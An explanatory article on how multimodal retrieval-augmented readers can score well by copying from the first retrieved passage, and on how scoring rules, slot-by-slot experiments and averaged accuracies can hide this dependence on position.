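# Right answers for the wrong reason: how copying by position inflates accuracy in multimodal retrieval-augmented evaluations

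## How multimodal retrieval-augmented systems work and how they are scored

A multimodal retrieval-augmented system answers a question about an image using material it looks up after receiving the question. A retriever searches a collection, such as Wikipedia, for items that seem relevant to the image and the question. A reader, usually a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images), then writes an answer based on the image, the question and the retrieved items. Developers add retrieval because a reader's parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training, often lacks detailed facts. Mensink, Uijlings and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Encyclopedic VQA* with questions about particular species and landmarks. Google's vision-language model PaLI answered 13.0% correctly unaided and 48.8% when it also received the Wikipedia section containing the answer. With the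 same section, PaLM, a Google language model that cannot process images, improved from 19.7% to 87.0%.

A reader that tends to copy from a fixed place in the retrieved material will be right whenever the answer happens to be there, so high accuracy does not necessarily show that the reader found and used the evidence.

### One question through the pipeline

Most of the relevant experiments concern knowledge-based visual question answering, where the image shows the subject of the question but not the answer. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2023) introduced one benchmark for this task, InfoSeek, in *Can Pre-trained Vision and Language Models Answer Visual Information-Seeking Questions?* One of its items pairs a photograph of Dominus Flevit, a church in Jerusalem, with the question "Who designed this building?" The picture does not give the answer, Antonio Barluzzi. Chen and colleagues generated 1.35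 million such items by turning facts from the database Wikidata into questions with hand-written templates, and paid annotators to write another 8,900. Encyclopedic-VQA, the benchmark of Mensink and colleagues, has 221,000 question-answer pairs, each with up to five images, and a knowledge base of two million Wikipedia pages. Its questions name the subject only by its general type ("this monastery"), so the text alone does not identify it.

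*Lost at the End* (Jieyuan Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical pipeline for both benchmarks. The retriever, PreFLMR, encodes the photograph and the question together and compares the result with the passages in a knowledge base, about 98,000 of them for InfoSeek. It returns the 50 best matches in order of estimated relevance, and the system keeps the first *k*, often ten.

The prompt begins with an instruction telling the reader to use the retrieved context and reply with a short phrase. The image comes next, followed by the question and then the passages as a numbered list. A passage's slot is its position in this list. Slot numbers start at zero, so the passage numbered 1 is in slot 0. If the system keeps the retriever's order, slot 0 holds the passage the retriever ranked highest.

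If retrieval has worked, one of the ten passages comes from the article on Dominus Flevit and names Barluzzi. This is the gold passage, the one that contains the correct answer. The others are distractors, which look relevant but do not contain the answer, such as an article on another church with another architect. A good retriever produces difficult distractors because it selects passages that resemble the one that answers the question.

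The reader then writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Jieyuan Liu and colleagues use frozen readers, meaning models with no further training for the task. These readers always choose the most probable next token, so their output has almost no randomness, and they stop after at most 32 tokens.

Retrieved material can also be images. *MRAG-BENCH* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,353 multiple-choice questions for which another picture is more useful than text. For example, a car seen from above is hard to identify without a view of the same model from the front. The gold item for these questions is a photograph. Guessing scores about 25%. Gold images raised accuracy by 5.82 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-4o and by 33.16 for human participants, so giving a reader good evidence does not guarantee that the reader can use it. In medicine, a system may pair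 a chest X-ray with retrieved text such as a radiology report. *The Cost of Context* (Jung and Wang, 2026) studies readers in this setting that receive an accurate document alongside the image.

### What the scoring rules credit

For free-text answers, a scorer compares what the reader wrote with one or more reference answers. Exact match gives credit only when the two strings are identical, usually after both are converted to lowercase and stripped of articles and punctuation. Strict exact match marks "USA" wrong when the reference is "United States of America", so Chen and colleagues supply several references for each text answer in InfoSeek, allow dates to be off by a year and accept numbers within 10%.

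Substring match gives credit when a reference answer appears anywhere in the reader's answer. It accepts a full sentence where a name would have been enough, but it also accepts an answer that lists the right name among wrong ones, and it can find "Rome" inside "Romero". A word-boundary version prevents this last error by matching only whole words. Jieyuan Liu and colleagues score InfoSeek by its exact-match rules and Encyclopedic-VQA mainly by substring, so their results for the two benchmarks differ in how strictly answers were scored as well as in subject.

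F1, common in other question-answering work, gives partial credit for shared words. Precision *P* is the share of words in the reader's answer that also occur in the reference, and recall *R* is the share of words in the reference that also occur in the reader's answer. F1 is then 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). The table applies the three rules to invented answers, with "Antonio Barluzzi" as the only reference.

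| Reader's answer | Exact match | Substring match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonio Barluzzi | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| The architect was Antonio Barluzzi | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Barluzzi | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Antonio Barluzzi or Antonio Vivaldi | 0 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Antonio Vivaldi | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Instead of counting words, Mensink and colleagues use BEM, a trained model that estimates whether two answers to a question mean the same thing. They count an answer as correct when its BEM score exceeds 0.5. "Barluzzi" would probably count as correct under this method.

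None of these rules, including BEM, uses the retrieved passages to compute the score. An architect's name gets the same score whether the reader copied it blindly from slot 0, found it by matching the photograph to the right article, or learned it in training.

Encyclopedic-VQA partly closes this gap because annotators marked the Wikipedia section that supports each answer. To test whether models were right "for the right reason", Mensink and colleagues split the results of a system that combined PaLM with Google Lens image search. Accuracy was 82.3% when the system had retrieved the correct section and 20.7% when it had not, the latter close to PaLM's accuracy without retrieval. The split shows that correct answers depend heavily on retrieving the correct section. It cannot show a preference for sections in a particular position, since the system usually passed PaLM only one.

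The retriever is scored separately by recall@*k*, the share of questions for which at least one gold passage appears among the first *k* results. In the InfoSeek sample of Jieyuan Liu and colleagues, PreFLMR placed a gold passage in the top ten for 254 of 496 questions (recall@10 of about 51%) and in the top 50 for 354 (recall@50 of about 71%). Given the top ten passages in their natural order, the reader Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba, answered 29.8% of InfoSeek questions correctly. Strict scoring accounts for part of the difference between 51% and 29.8%, but recall@*k* also counts a gold passage at rank ten the same as one at rank one. Jieyuan Liu and colleagues call it the wrong metric for deployed systems because, in their controlled measurements on both benchmarks, readers used a gold passage far better in slot 0 than in the last slot.

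### Slot, location and the shapes of position effects

Researchers use the word "position" for both the slot of a passage and the location of the answer within a passage. An answer can be early in one sense and late in the other, as when Barluzzi's name appears in the last sentence of the passage in slot 0. Jieyuan Liu and colleagues vary only the slot and put location outside the scope of their study. Jung and Wang divide a single document into five segments and ask which one holds the evidence. Because the slot never varies in their setup, a preference for the end of that document is weak evidence about whether the same reader would favour the last of ten passages.

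Primacy is a preference for material early in the context, and recency is a preference for material late in it. When a model has both, its accuracy is higher with the evidence at either end of the context than in the middle, so a plot of accuracy against position is U-shaped.

The U-shape became widely known through *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023; journal version 2024), a study of text-only models. It used 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and gave each model 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which, the gold passage, contained the answer. The researchers varied the position of the gold passage and scored answers by substring match. With 20 passages, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 75.8% of the questions correctly when the gold passage came first, 53.8% when it came tenth and 63.2% when it came last. Without any passages it answered 56.1% correctly, slightly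 more than when the gold passage came tenth. The size and direction of the effect varied by model. Anthropic's Claude-1.3 stayed between 55.9% and 60.1% at all the positions tested, and the smallest Llama-2 model, from Meta, favoured only the end of the list. In a separate test with ordinary search results, accuracy levelled off long before recall did, and using 50 passages instead of 20 improved GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy by only about 1.5%. These models are now several generations old. *HELMET* (2024) extended the test to contexts of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally favoured material near the end, although some still favoured the beginning.

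Position matters partly because of how a transformer, the type of neural network behind these readers, combines information. It represents each token as a mixture of other tokens, weighted by attention. Causal masking lets a token draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so early text influences everything after it, both directly and through the tokens in between. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that in a simplified network made only of attention layers, this influence becomes concentrated on the first token as the number of layers grows. Position encodings, which give the network information about word order, often favour recent text instead. One of them, ALiBi, lowers the attention between two tokens in proportion to their distance. According to Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias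 in Transformers*, residual connections, which carry each token's representation forward alongside the output of attention, also favour recent text, and the combined effects often produce a U-shaped pattern in which the beginning and end of the text have the most influence. In a related phenomenon called the attention sink, the first few tokens receive disproportionately high attention. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) connects this with the causal mask.

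This theory gives a reason to expect position effects, but it does not predict which passage a given reader will copy. The prompt described above starts with the instruction and the image, and slot 0 begins after the question.

### A reader that only copies

Suppose a retriever returns ten passages for each of 100 questions. It puts the gold passage in slot 0 for 70 questions, somewhere in slots 1 to 9 for another 20, and misses it for the remaining 10. The reader ignores the image and the other nine passages, and copies the first phrase of the right type from slot 0, such as a name for a "who" question or a year for a "when" question. Assume this phrase is always correct in a gold passage and always wrong in a distractor.

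When the article on Dominus Flevit is in slot 0, this reader answers "Antonio Barluzzi", and every scoring rule above gives it full marks. Its accuracy over the 100 questions is 70%. If each question's ten passages were in random order, the gold passage would be in slot 0 for about 9 questions, a tenth of the 90 for which the retriever found it. Accuracy would fall to about 9%, while recall@10 would stay at 90%.

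## When a correct answer counts as right for the wrong reason

The copying reader just described would name the wrong architect if the gold passage were in slot 9 instead of slot 0. Jung and Wang use the term "positional coincidence" for a success that depends on placement in this way. More precisely, a correct answer is a positional coincidence if it would have been wrong had the same evidence appeared elsewhere in the context, with all else unchanged.

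Let *Y*(*s*) be 1 if the reader answers a question correctly with the gold passage in slot *s*, and 0 otherwise. The distractors and their order stay the same for every *s*. A correct answer with the gold passage in slot 0 (*Y*(0) = 1) is a positional coincidence relative to slot 9 if *Y*(9) = 0.

Statisticians have a general name for the share of correct answers that meet this condition. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity (PN) as the probability that an effect would not have occurred without a certain cause, given that both did occur. Epidemiologists ask the same thing about people who fell ill after exposure to a hazard: how many would have stayed healthy without it? Here the cause is the favoured slot and the effect is a correct answer. Let *a* be accuracy with the gold passage in the favoured slot and *b* accuracy with it in the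 comparison slot. If the experimenter chooses the slot without regard to the question, the bounds of Tian and Pearl become

(*a* − *b*)/*a* ≤ PN ≤ min(*a*, 1 − *b*)/*a*

with zero as the lower bound if *b* is larger than *a*.

Such bounds can be loose. When the gold passage moved from first to tenth, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy dropped from 75.8% to 53.8%, so between 29% and 61% of the answers that were correct with the passage first would have been wrong with it tenth. The lower figure is exact only if no answer changes from wrong to right when the passage moves to tenth. Epidemiologists usually have to accept a range like this because they can't observe the same patient both exposed and unexposed. But a frozen reader with no randomness in its output can answer the same question under both arrangements, so an experimenter can count how many answers change from right to wrong.

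### What the definition leaves open

"Elsewhere" is vague when a prompt has ten slots. One answer may fail only when the gold passage is in slot 5, while another fails whenever it is outside slot 0. The first pattern could come from one awkward arrangement of passages, but the second suggests that the model is following a positional rule. Anyone counting positional coincidences therefore needs to specify the comparison slot or report how many of the other slots make the answer fail.

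Moving the gold passage also moves other passages. When it goes from slot 0 to slot 9, the nine distractors each move up one slot, and one of them takes first place. Jieyuan Liu and colleagues keep the identity and order of the distractors fixed, which is as close as a list allows to changing only the gold passage's position. The answer may still change either because the gold passage lost first place or because an unusually persuasive distractor gained it. Moving evidence within a passage is harder still, because a sentence may depend on earlier ones. For example, "He also designed Dominus Flevit" makes no sense at the start of an article, before Barluzzi has been named.

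The definition also shows that an answer depends on position, but not why. A reader could study the passage in slot 0 carefully, compare it with the photograph, and extract the architect correctly without ever looking at the other nine passages. Its answer would fail the counterfactual just as a blind copy does. But the reader understood what it read, so "right for the wrong reason" seems too harsh, and "right from too little reading" would be fairer.

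When slot 0 holds an article on a different church, a blind copier names that church's architect, while a selective reader detects the mismatch and either declines to answer or answers from memory. In the experiments of Jieyuan Liu and colleagues, wrong answers most often appeared in whichever passage was in slot 0 or 1. In one example, a reader was asked who operates Dresden's main station, with the gold passage in slot 9. It gave the operator of the Munich underground, taken from the distractor the retriever had ranked highest. This looks like copying without a check, but a selective reader that is bad at checking would make the same mistake, and a prompt that requires a short phrase gives it little room to decline.

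### Guesses, memory and misplaced faith in text

A lucky guess is right by chance and doesn't depend on the passages. If the reader samples its tokens at random, the same prompt can produce a right guess in one run and a wrong one in the next, and an experimenter could mistake the change for an effect of position. Always choosing the most probable token prevents this, but any small edit to a prompt can still change the answer when the top candidates are almost equally probable. A single changed answer is therefore much weaker evidence of a positional heuristic than many changes in the same direction, with the wrong answers coming from the favoured slot.

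An answer from parametric knowledge stays the same however the passages are rearranged, so it is not a positional coincidence, but it can still be right for a different wrong reason. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) studies text-only systems that cite their sources. Such a system may answer from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cite a passage that happens to agree. Up to 57% of the citations in the paper's experiments were unfaithful in this sense. The paper counts a citation as faithful only if the cited document was retrieved, supports the statement, and causally affected it. An answer copied blindly from a gold passage in slot 0 would meet all three requirements, because the passage did produce the answer, even though the system chose that passage only for its place in the list.

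Readers also sometimes follow text over the image. Jung and Wang call one form of this visual blindness and treat it as a separate failure from positional bias. *Words or Vision* (2025) reports that when a relevant text contradicted the picture, vision-language models tended to follow the text, open models more than proprietary ones. This failure does not require positional bias, since a reader that favoured every passage equally over the image would give the same answers if the passages moved. The two failures can occur together, as when a reader drops a correct reading of an X-ray in favour of the last sentence of a report.

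Position sensitivity is broader than positional coincidence. It covers any change in the answer when evidence moves, including changes from wrong to right and from one wrong answer to another. It can also arise without copying by position, for example if a long prompt makes a reader less reliable at extracting facts from later passages. A drop in accuracy between slots is evidence of sensitivity, but calling the lost answers coincidences in the full sense requires evidence that a positional heuristic produced them.

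### Knowing the answer and copying it too

Suppose the reader has memorized that Barluzzi designed Dominus Flevit, and his name also appears in slot 0. Even if the reader copied its original answer from that slot, it may still answer correctly from memory when the passage moves. The original answer then passes the counterfactual.

Philosophers know this as a general weakness of counterfactual accounts of cause. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates it with two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at the same bottle. If both rocks hit at once, either would have shattered the bottle alone, so the shattering depends on neither throw by itself (overdetermination). If Suzy's rock arrives first, it breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have done so a moment later (preemption). For experiments on components inside neural networks, Mueller recommends testing combinations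 of causes and adding a suspected cause as well as removing it. For a retrieval system, that would mean also running the question with no passages, and putting a false name in slot 0 to see whether the reader repeats it.

The table shows the answers six imaginary readers would give about Dominus Flevit. In the middle arrangement, slot 0 holds an article on another church.

| Reader | Gold passage in slot 0 | Gold passage in slot 9 | No passages | Positional coincidence? |
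|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the first name in slot 0 | Barluzzi | Other architect | Guess | Yes |
| Checks slot 0 against the photograph and ignores the rest | Barluzzi | Declines or guesses | Guess | Yes |
| Knows the answer but prefers to copy slot 0 | Barluzzi | Other architect | Barluzzi | Yes |
| Copies slot 0 unless it conflicts with memory | Barluzzi | Barluzzi | Barluzzi | No |
| Answers from memory and ignores the passages | Barluzzi | Barluzzi | Barluzzi | No |
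| Matches all ten passages to the photograph | Barluzzi | Barluzzi | Guess | No |

Suppose one reader copies from a passage unless it contradicts its memory, and another ignores the passages entirely. On a question both can answer from memory, they give the same answers wherever the passages are placed. Even putting a false name in slot 0 would not tell them apart, so an experimenter would have to examine the network's internal workings. A count based on moving passages can therefore miss some copying. Jieyuan Liu and colleagues did not separate parametric from retrieved knowledge, and they point out that answers from memory would shrink a position effect rather than create one.

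### A passage that nobody matched to the image

A reader can copy from the right article without comparing it with the photograph. Jieyuan Liu and colleagues ran the same InfoSeek prompts with and without the image. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing the image lowered accuracy by 4.0 percentage points when the gold passage came first, 15.1 when it was in the middle and 10.1 when it came last. With the gold passage first, the reader still answered 41.1% of the questions correctly without the image. On Encyclopedic-VQA they found no clear difference at any position, so the pattern may be specific to InfoSeek.

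"Who designed this building?" has no definite answer without the picture. A reader that answers correctly without using the picture must be relying on a passage's position, on memory, or on some clue in the text, such as only one of the ten passages naming an architect. Whether this counts as a failure depends on which part of the system is being evaluated. The retriever used the photograph to choose and rank the passages, so the whole system's answer rests partly on the image. But the reader may not have used the image, in which case treating its benchmark score as evidence of visual understanding would credit it with the retriever's work.

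### Two passages with the same answer

When a prompt contains two gold passages, the model may give the same answer after one is moved, because the other still supplies it. Such redundancy is common, as 240 of the 496 InfoSeek questions that Jieyuan Liu and colleagues used had at least two suitable passages among the retriever's top 50. They ran Qwen2.5-VL-7B on these 240 questions with one or two gold passages in chosen slots.

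| Slots holding a gold passage | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50.8% |
| 4 | 37.5% |
| 9 | 34.6% |
| 0 and 4 | 51.3% |
| 0 and 9 | 53.8% |
| 4 and 9 | 41.7% |

With gold passages in slots 0 and 9, the reader answered 129 questions correctly, and the researchers could attribute only 6 of those answers uniquely to the passage in slot 9. Moving the earlier passage from slot 0 to slot 4 lowered accuracy by about 12 points, although the prompt still contained the answer twice. Many of the answers given with passages in slots 0 and 9 therefore depended on slot 0, even though slot 9 also held the answer. The two passages were nearly always different extracts from one Wikipedia article, so the result applies to repeated evidence and not to questions that require combining two facts. When several passages hold the answer, the experimenter has to move all of them out of the favoured slot before counting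 a correct answer as independent of that slot.

### Is it reasonable to trust the first passage?

Since a retriever puts its best match first, a reader that leans towards slot 0 could be using the order sensibly.

By Bayes' rule, the defence justifies a strong initial trust in slot 0 that good evidence can overturn. With the invented retriever of the previous section, slot 0 held the gold passage for 70 questions and each later slot for about 2.2, if the other 20 are evenly spread. Before reading anything, the odds in favour of slot 0 over slot 5 are therefore about 32 to 1. If the photograph and question fit the passage in slot 5 ten times better than the one in slot 0, the odds still favour slot 0 by about 3 to 1, and a rational reader should choose it. If they fit a hundred times better, the odds favour slot 5 by about 3 to 1 and the reader should switch, which a blind copier never does.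 The argument also implies that trust in slot 0 should fade when the order carries no information.

"Lost in the Middle" tested something close to this on text-only models by shuffling the distractors and stating in the prompt that the search results were in random order. Accuracy fell slightly when the gold passage was at the very beginning and rose slightly when it was in the middle or at the end, but the U-shape remained. A learned expectation about search results may therefore explain a small part of the preference, but it probably doesn't explain most of it unless the models failed to act on the statement about random order.

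Training experiments give the rational account mixed support. For *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trained small language models from scratch to recall items from 64-item lists. Models that had to repeat only the last few items developed recency, as expected if models adapt to where useful information lies. Models that had to recall the whole list tended to start from the beginning, even though every item mattered equally. A recurrent network, which also reads from left to right, showed the same tendency, while T5, whose encoder reads in both directions, did not. Salvatore and colleagues regard these preferences as adaptations to the task within the architecture's limits. But if a preference for early items can develop where they are no more useful than late ones, a preference for slot 0 does not show that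 the reader has learned to rely on good retrievers.

The premise about rankings doesn't always hold either. *OpenDecoder* (2026) notes that the top-ranked document is not always more informative than the second. *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?* (2025) tested real search results and found no significant advantage for the retriever's order over a random one.

Even where the prior is sound, the copying reader's 70% measures only how often the retriever ranked the gold passage first. With a retriever that does this for 80 questions in 100, the reader's apparent accuracy would rise by ten points without any change in the reader. Copying by position may be perfectly acceptable in a finished product, but the score it produces is close to worthless as a measure of how well the reader understands images and passages.

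Shuffling the retrieved results separates the effect of their order from the effect of their content, because it destroys the ranking and keeps the content. *Query-focused and Memory-aware Reranker for Long Context Processing* (2026) applied this check to a reranker, a model that reorders a retriever's results. The shuffled lists scored near chance. Given these lists, the reranker lost at most 3.4 points of recall in its top three results and still outperformed the retriever's original ranking, so its score reflected more than the order it received.

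### Earlier work on language inference and question answering

The concern is older than multimodal retrieval. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A model may correctly judge that "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but do so using the crude rule that a sentence implies any other sentence built from its words. The same rule wrongly accepts that "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The actor was paid by the judge". In MNLI, a standard training set, 2,158 examples supported this rule and only 261 contradicted it, so a model had little to gain from learning a better one.

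McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS around this rule and two narrower ones, under which the first sentence implies any unbroken stretch of its words or any complete grammatical unit within it. The rules give the right label for half of its 30,000 examples and the wrong label for the rest. Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, then one of the strongest language models, were nearly perfect where the rules were right. Where the rules were wrong, accuracy was below 10% in most cases, against 50% for guessing. People recruited online scored 75% and 77% on the two halves, so the examples that broke the rules were not simply harder. Adding 30,000 similar examples to the training data largely fixed the models' errors on HANS, but the improvement did not always extend to sentence types left out of the added examples.

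*Look at the First Sentence* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to position. Its models answered a question by marking where the answer starts and ends in a single passage, so the experiment concerns location within a passage rather than slots. The researchers trained the models on only 28,263 of the 87,599 training questions in SQuAD, a standard reading test, choosing those whose answers were in the first sentence. They then tested the models on ordinary SQuAD questions, with answers anywhere in the passage.

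| BERT's training data | F1, answer in first sentence | F1, answer in later sentence | F1, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-sentence answers only | 85.81 | 12.12 | 37.48 |
| First-sentence answers only, with correction | 85.15 | 79.79 | 81.64 |
| All SQuAD training questions | 88.68 | 88.61 | 88.63 |

A random training sample of the same size gave an overall F1 of 85.06, so the shortage of data was not the cause. If the test questions had been as skewed as the training questions, BERT would have scored 85.81 and the problem would not have shown. Ko and colleagues accept that learning where answers usually appear can raise scores on test data with the same pattern. They object because there is no guarantee that real passages will follow that pattern, and the same objection applies to trusting a retriever's first result.

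Shuffling the sentences of the training passages recovered most of the loss, with an F1 of 81.90. Ko and colleagues did not consider this a solution because a model cannot learn to reason across sentences from scrambled text. Their own correction adds a bonus to the model's score for each word in the first sentence, scaled by a weight that the model learns for each question. Because the bonus already accounts for the answer being in the first sentence, the model gains little from learning this and has to learn how the words relate to the question. The bonus is used only in training and removed at test time. The method also worked when answers were confined to other sentences, but it recovered less of the loss on news articles, where it raised BERT's F1 from 27.99 to 44.50, compared with 69.94 after training on the full data.

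Developers of retrieval systems now shuffle whole documents in training for much the same purpose, as in *A Unified Model and Document Representation for On-Device Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) and *OpenDecoder*. Ko and colleagues expected position bias to be milder in models that write out an answer, as the readers in multimodal systems do, than in models that mark its place in the text. They did not test this prediction.

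## How an average accuracy hides dependence on position

When a reader's accuracy depends on where the gold passage is, its average score depends partly on how often the gold passage appears in each position in the benchmark. The average alone does not show how large this effect is.

### An average weighted by position

Suppose the gold passage is in slot *s* for a share *w*(*s*) of a benchmark's questions, and a reader answers a fraction *a*(*s*) of those questions correctly. With *k* slots, the reported accuracy is

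*w*(0) × *a*(0) + *w*(1) × *a*(1) + … + *w*(*k* − 1) × *a*(*k* − 1)

Questions for which the retriever found no gold passage add one more term of the same form. The formula holds for any reader and any score averaged over questions, because it only sorts the questions into groups and adds them up again. With two groups, it can also be solved for each group's share of the questions. Ko and colleagues trained a BERT model only on first-sentence answers. Its F1 scores of 85.81 on such answers, 12.12 on the rest and 37.48 overall imply that about 34% of the test questions had their answer in the first sentence.

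Jieyuan Liu and colleagues measured three of these accuracies for Qwen2.5-VL-7B by moving the gold passage within a list of ten. The model scored 45.2% with the passage in slot 0, 32.3% in slot 4 and 28.6% in slot 9. The table shows what the model would score under three invented layouts that always place the gold passage in one of these three slots.

| Gold first | Gold in the middle | Gold last | Reported accuracy |
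|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 10% | 41.0% |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 35.4% |
| 10% | 20% | 70% | 31.0% |

The top row is 0.70 × 45.2 + 0.20 × 32.3 + 0.10 × 28.6. Compared with the even split, 5.6 of its 41.0 points come from the benchmark's layout. In general, the layout contributes the sum, over all slots, of

(*w*(*s*) − 1/*k*) × (*a*(*s*) − *ā*)

where *ā* is the plain average of the slot accuracies. In the top row, the first slot contributes 3.6 points, the middle 0.4 and the last 1.6. The sum is zero if every slot holds the same share of gold passages or if the reader is equally accurate everywhere. It is positive when the gold passage tends to be where the reader does best.

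Using three slots to represent all ten probably understates the layout's contribution, because an even split over ten slots would put only a tenth of the gold passages in slot 0, not a third. If accuracy in the seven untested slots were between 28.6% and 32.3%, the even-split average would be between 30.6% and 33.2%, and the layout would contribute 8 to 10 points. Accuracy in slot 1 may well be above 32.3%, though, which would reduce that contribution. The contribution may also be smaller because the accuracy gap between the first and last slots was 8.7 points, instead of 16.5, on the 254 questions for which the retriever ranked a gold passage in its top ten.

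### Two readers with the same score

Suppose a retriever returns five passages and puts the gold passage in slot 0 for 80% of questions. Reader A reads all five passages every time and answers 60% of questions correctly, wherever the gold passage is. Reader B reads the passages for a random half of the questions and gets 40% of that half right. For the other half, it copies from slot 0, which gives the correct answer only when the gold passage is there. Its accuracy is also 60% (0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 80%).

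If the five passages were in random order, the gold passage would be in slot 0 for only 20% of the questions. Reader A would still score 60%, but Reader B would fall to 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 20%, or 30%. In the original order, two thirds of Reader B's correct answers came from copying.

The original score cannot separate the two because it gives one equation with two unknowns. If *x* is accuracy with the gold passage in slot 0 and *y* is accuracy with it elsewhere, a score of 60% means only that 0.8*x* + 0.2*y* = 60%. Reader A fits this equation with *x* = 60% and *y* = 60%, Reader B fits it with *x* = 70% and *y* = 20%, and another reader could fit it with *x* = 75% and *y* = 0%. Testing more questions makes the 60% more precise but doesn't narrow the possible combinations of *x* and *y*.

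Reporting *x* and *y* separately would show the difference between A and B, but it would not prove that B copies. Reader C also reads everything, but the questions with the gold passage first are easier, perhaps because they concern famous buildings that both the retriever and the reader recognize. C therefore gets 70% of these questions right and 20% of the rest.

| Reader | Original order, gold in slot 0 | Original order, gold elsewhere | Original order, all questions | Random order, all questions |
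|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, reads everything | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B, copies for half the questions | 70% | 20% | 60% | 30% |
| C, reads everything but finds some questions harder | 70% | 20% | 60% | 60% |

If an evaluation presents each question's passages in only one order, the gold passage appears in only one slot. A breakdown of accuracy by slot therefore compares different questions, and it can't show whether any particular answer would change if the gold passage were moved.

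Something similar has happened with retrievers. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) trained eight language models as dense retrievers, which turn questions and documents into vectors and compare them. They trained one version of each model on questions about the first third of a Wikipedia article, and another on an even mixture of questions about the beginning, middle and end. The table gives average scores on three standard text collections, using nDCG@10, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top of the first ten results.

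| Collection | Where the evidence tends to be | Trained on beginnings | Trained on an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Strongly concentrated near the beginning | 0.491 | 0.357 |
| HotpotQA | Strongly concentrated near the beginning | 0.338 | 0.284 |
| SciFact | More spread out | 0.351 | 0.393 |

Training on beginnings gives a higher average score over the three collections than training on the mixture, 0.393 to 0.345. On a test that covers early and late answers separately, training on the mixture gives the higher score for all eight models. Qwen3-0.6B, for example, averaged 0.546 after training on beginnings and 0.655 after training on the mixture. The collections differ in subject and task as well as layout, so position may not explain the whole reversal. Yu and colleagues conclude only that standard scores can partly reflect where the evidence appears.

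The Position Sensitivity Index from *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) summarizes such differences in one number. It equals one minus the ratio of the worst position's score to the best position's score. The index is 0 for Reader A, 0.71 for Reader B, and 0.37 for the three Qwen2.5-VL-7B accuracies. A reader that was right 2% of the time in every slot would also have an index of 0, so the index is informative only alongside the average.

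### Gains and losses that cancel

An average can also stay almost still while many individual answers change. To measure this for retrieval, Jung and Wang compare each answer with the one the same reader gives without retrieved material. The correction rate *C* is the share of initially wrong answers that retrieval puts right. The degradation rate *D* is the share of initially right answers that it spoils. If *A* is accuracy without retrieval, accuracy with retrieval is

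*A* × (1 − *D*) + (1 − *A*) × *C*

One of their tests uses satellite images from NWPU-RESISC45, which covers 45 types of scene, such as airports and forests. The reader has to name the type of land, with a context of one Wikipedia paragraph about the correct type and four distractors. SkySenseGPT, a vision-language model built for such images, scored 68.90% without retrieval and 65.74% with it, which looks like a small loss.

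Retrieval corrected 44.68% of SkySenseGPT's wrong answers (the correction rate) and made 24.75% of its right answers wrong (the degradation rate). Of every 100 questions, SkySenseGPT originally answered about 69 correctly. Retrieval made about 17 of those answers wrong (0.689 × 24.75) and corrected about 14 of the other 31 (0.311 × 44.68). Accuracy therefore fell by only about three points, although about 31 of every 100 answers changed between right and wrong. The same calculation works for the other readers that Jung and Wang tested with all-or-nothing scoring.

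| Reader and test | Accuracy without retrieval | Accuracy with retrieval | Spoiled per 100 questions | Corrected per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkySenseGPT, satellite images | 68.90% | 65.74% | 17.1 | 13.9 |
| EarthDial, satellite images | 93.13% | 91.28% | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, FACET | 84.91% | 84.34% | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-VL, FACET | 90.24% | 90.89% | 2.4 | 3.0 |

Jung and Wang also report the ratio *C*/*D*, which is better when higher for a given reader. Comparing different readers by this ratio can mislead, because retrieval raises accuracy only if *C*/*D* exceeds *A*/(1 − *A*). Retrieval lowered the accuracy of both EarthDial, which has a ratio of 9.40, and SkySenseGPT, which has a ratio of 1.81. EarthDial was already right 93% of the time, so it had few errors to correct and would have needed a ratio above 13.6.

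These rates do not show that position caused the changes. In the FACET test, a reader writes a short story about a person in a photograph, and the scorer checks whether its pronouns match the person's recorded gender. The retrieved text is a gender-neutral introduction to the person's profession, so it contains no answer to copy. Qwen2.5-VL's answers still changed between right and wrong for almost 9 questions in 100. A high correction rate does not show good reading either, because the reader may have copied from a position that happened to hold the right answer.

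Rearranging a prompt can also correct some answers while making others wrong. When Jieyuan Liu and colleagues moved the image from before the passages to after them, with the gold passage in the middle, 67 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers went from right to wrong. The number of correct answers fell by only 52, so 15 others must have gone from wrong to right.

The arithmetic changes when answers can earn partial credit. For chest X-rays, Jung and Wang extract the medical findings from the reader's report and use F1 to compare them with those in the true report. In the main text, they describe the two rates as shares of answers that cross a threshold between failure and success. In the appendix, they instead define *C* as the average number of points gained among answers that started below a perfect score, and *D* as the average number lost among answers that started above zero.

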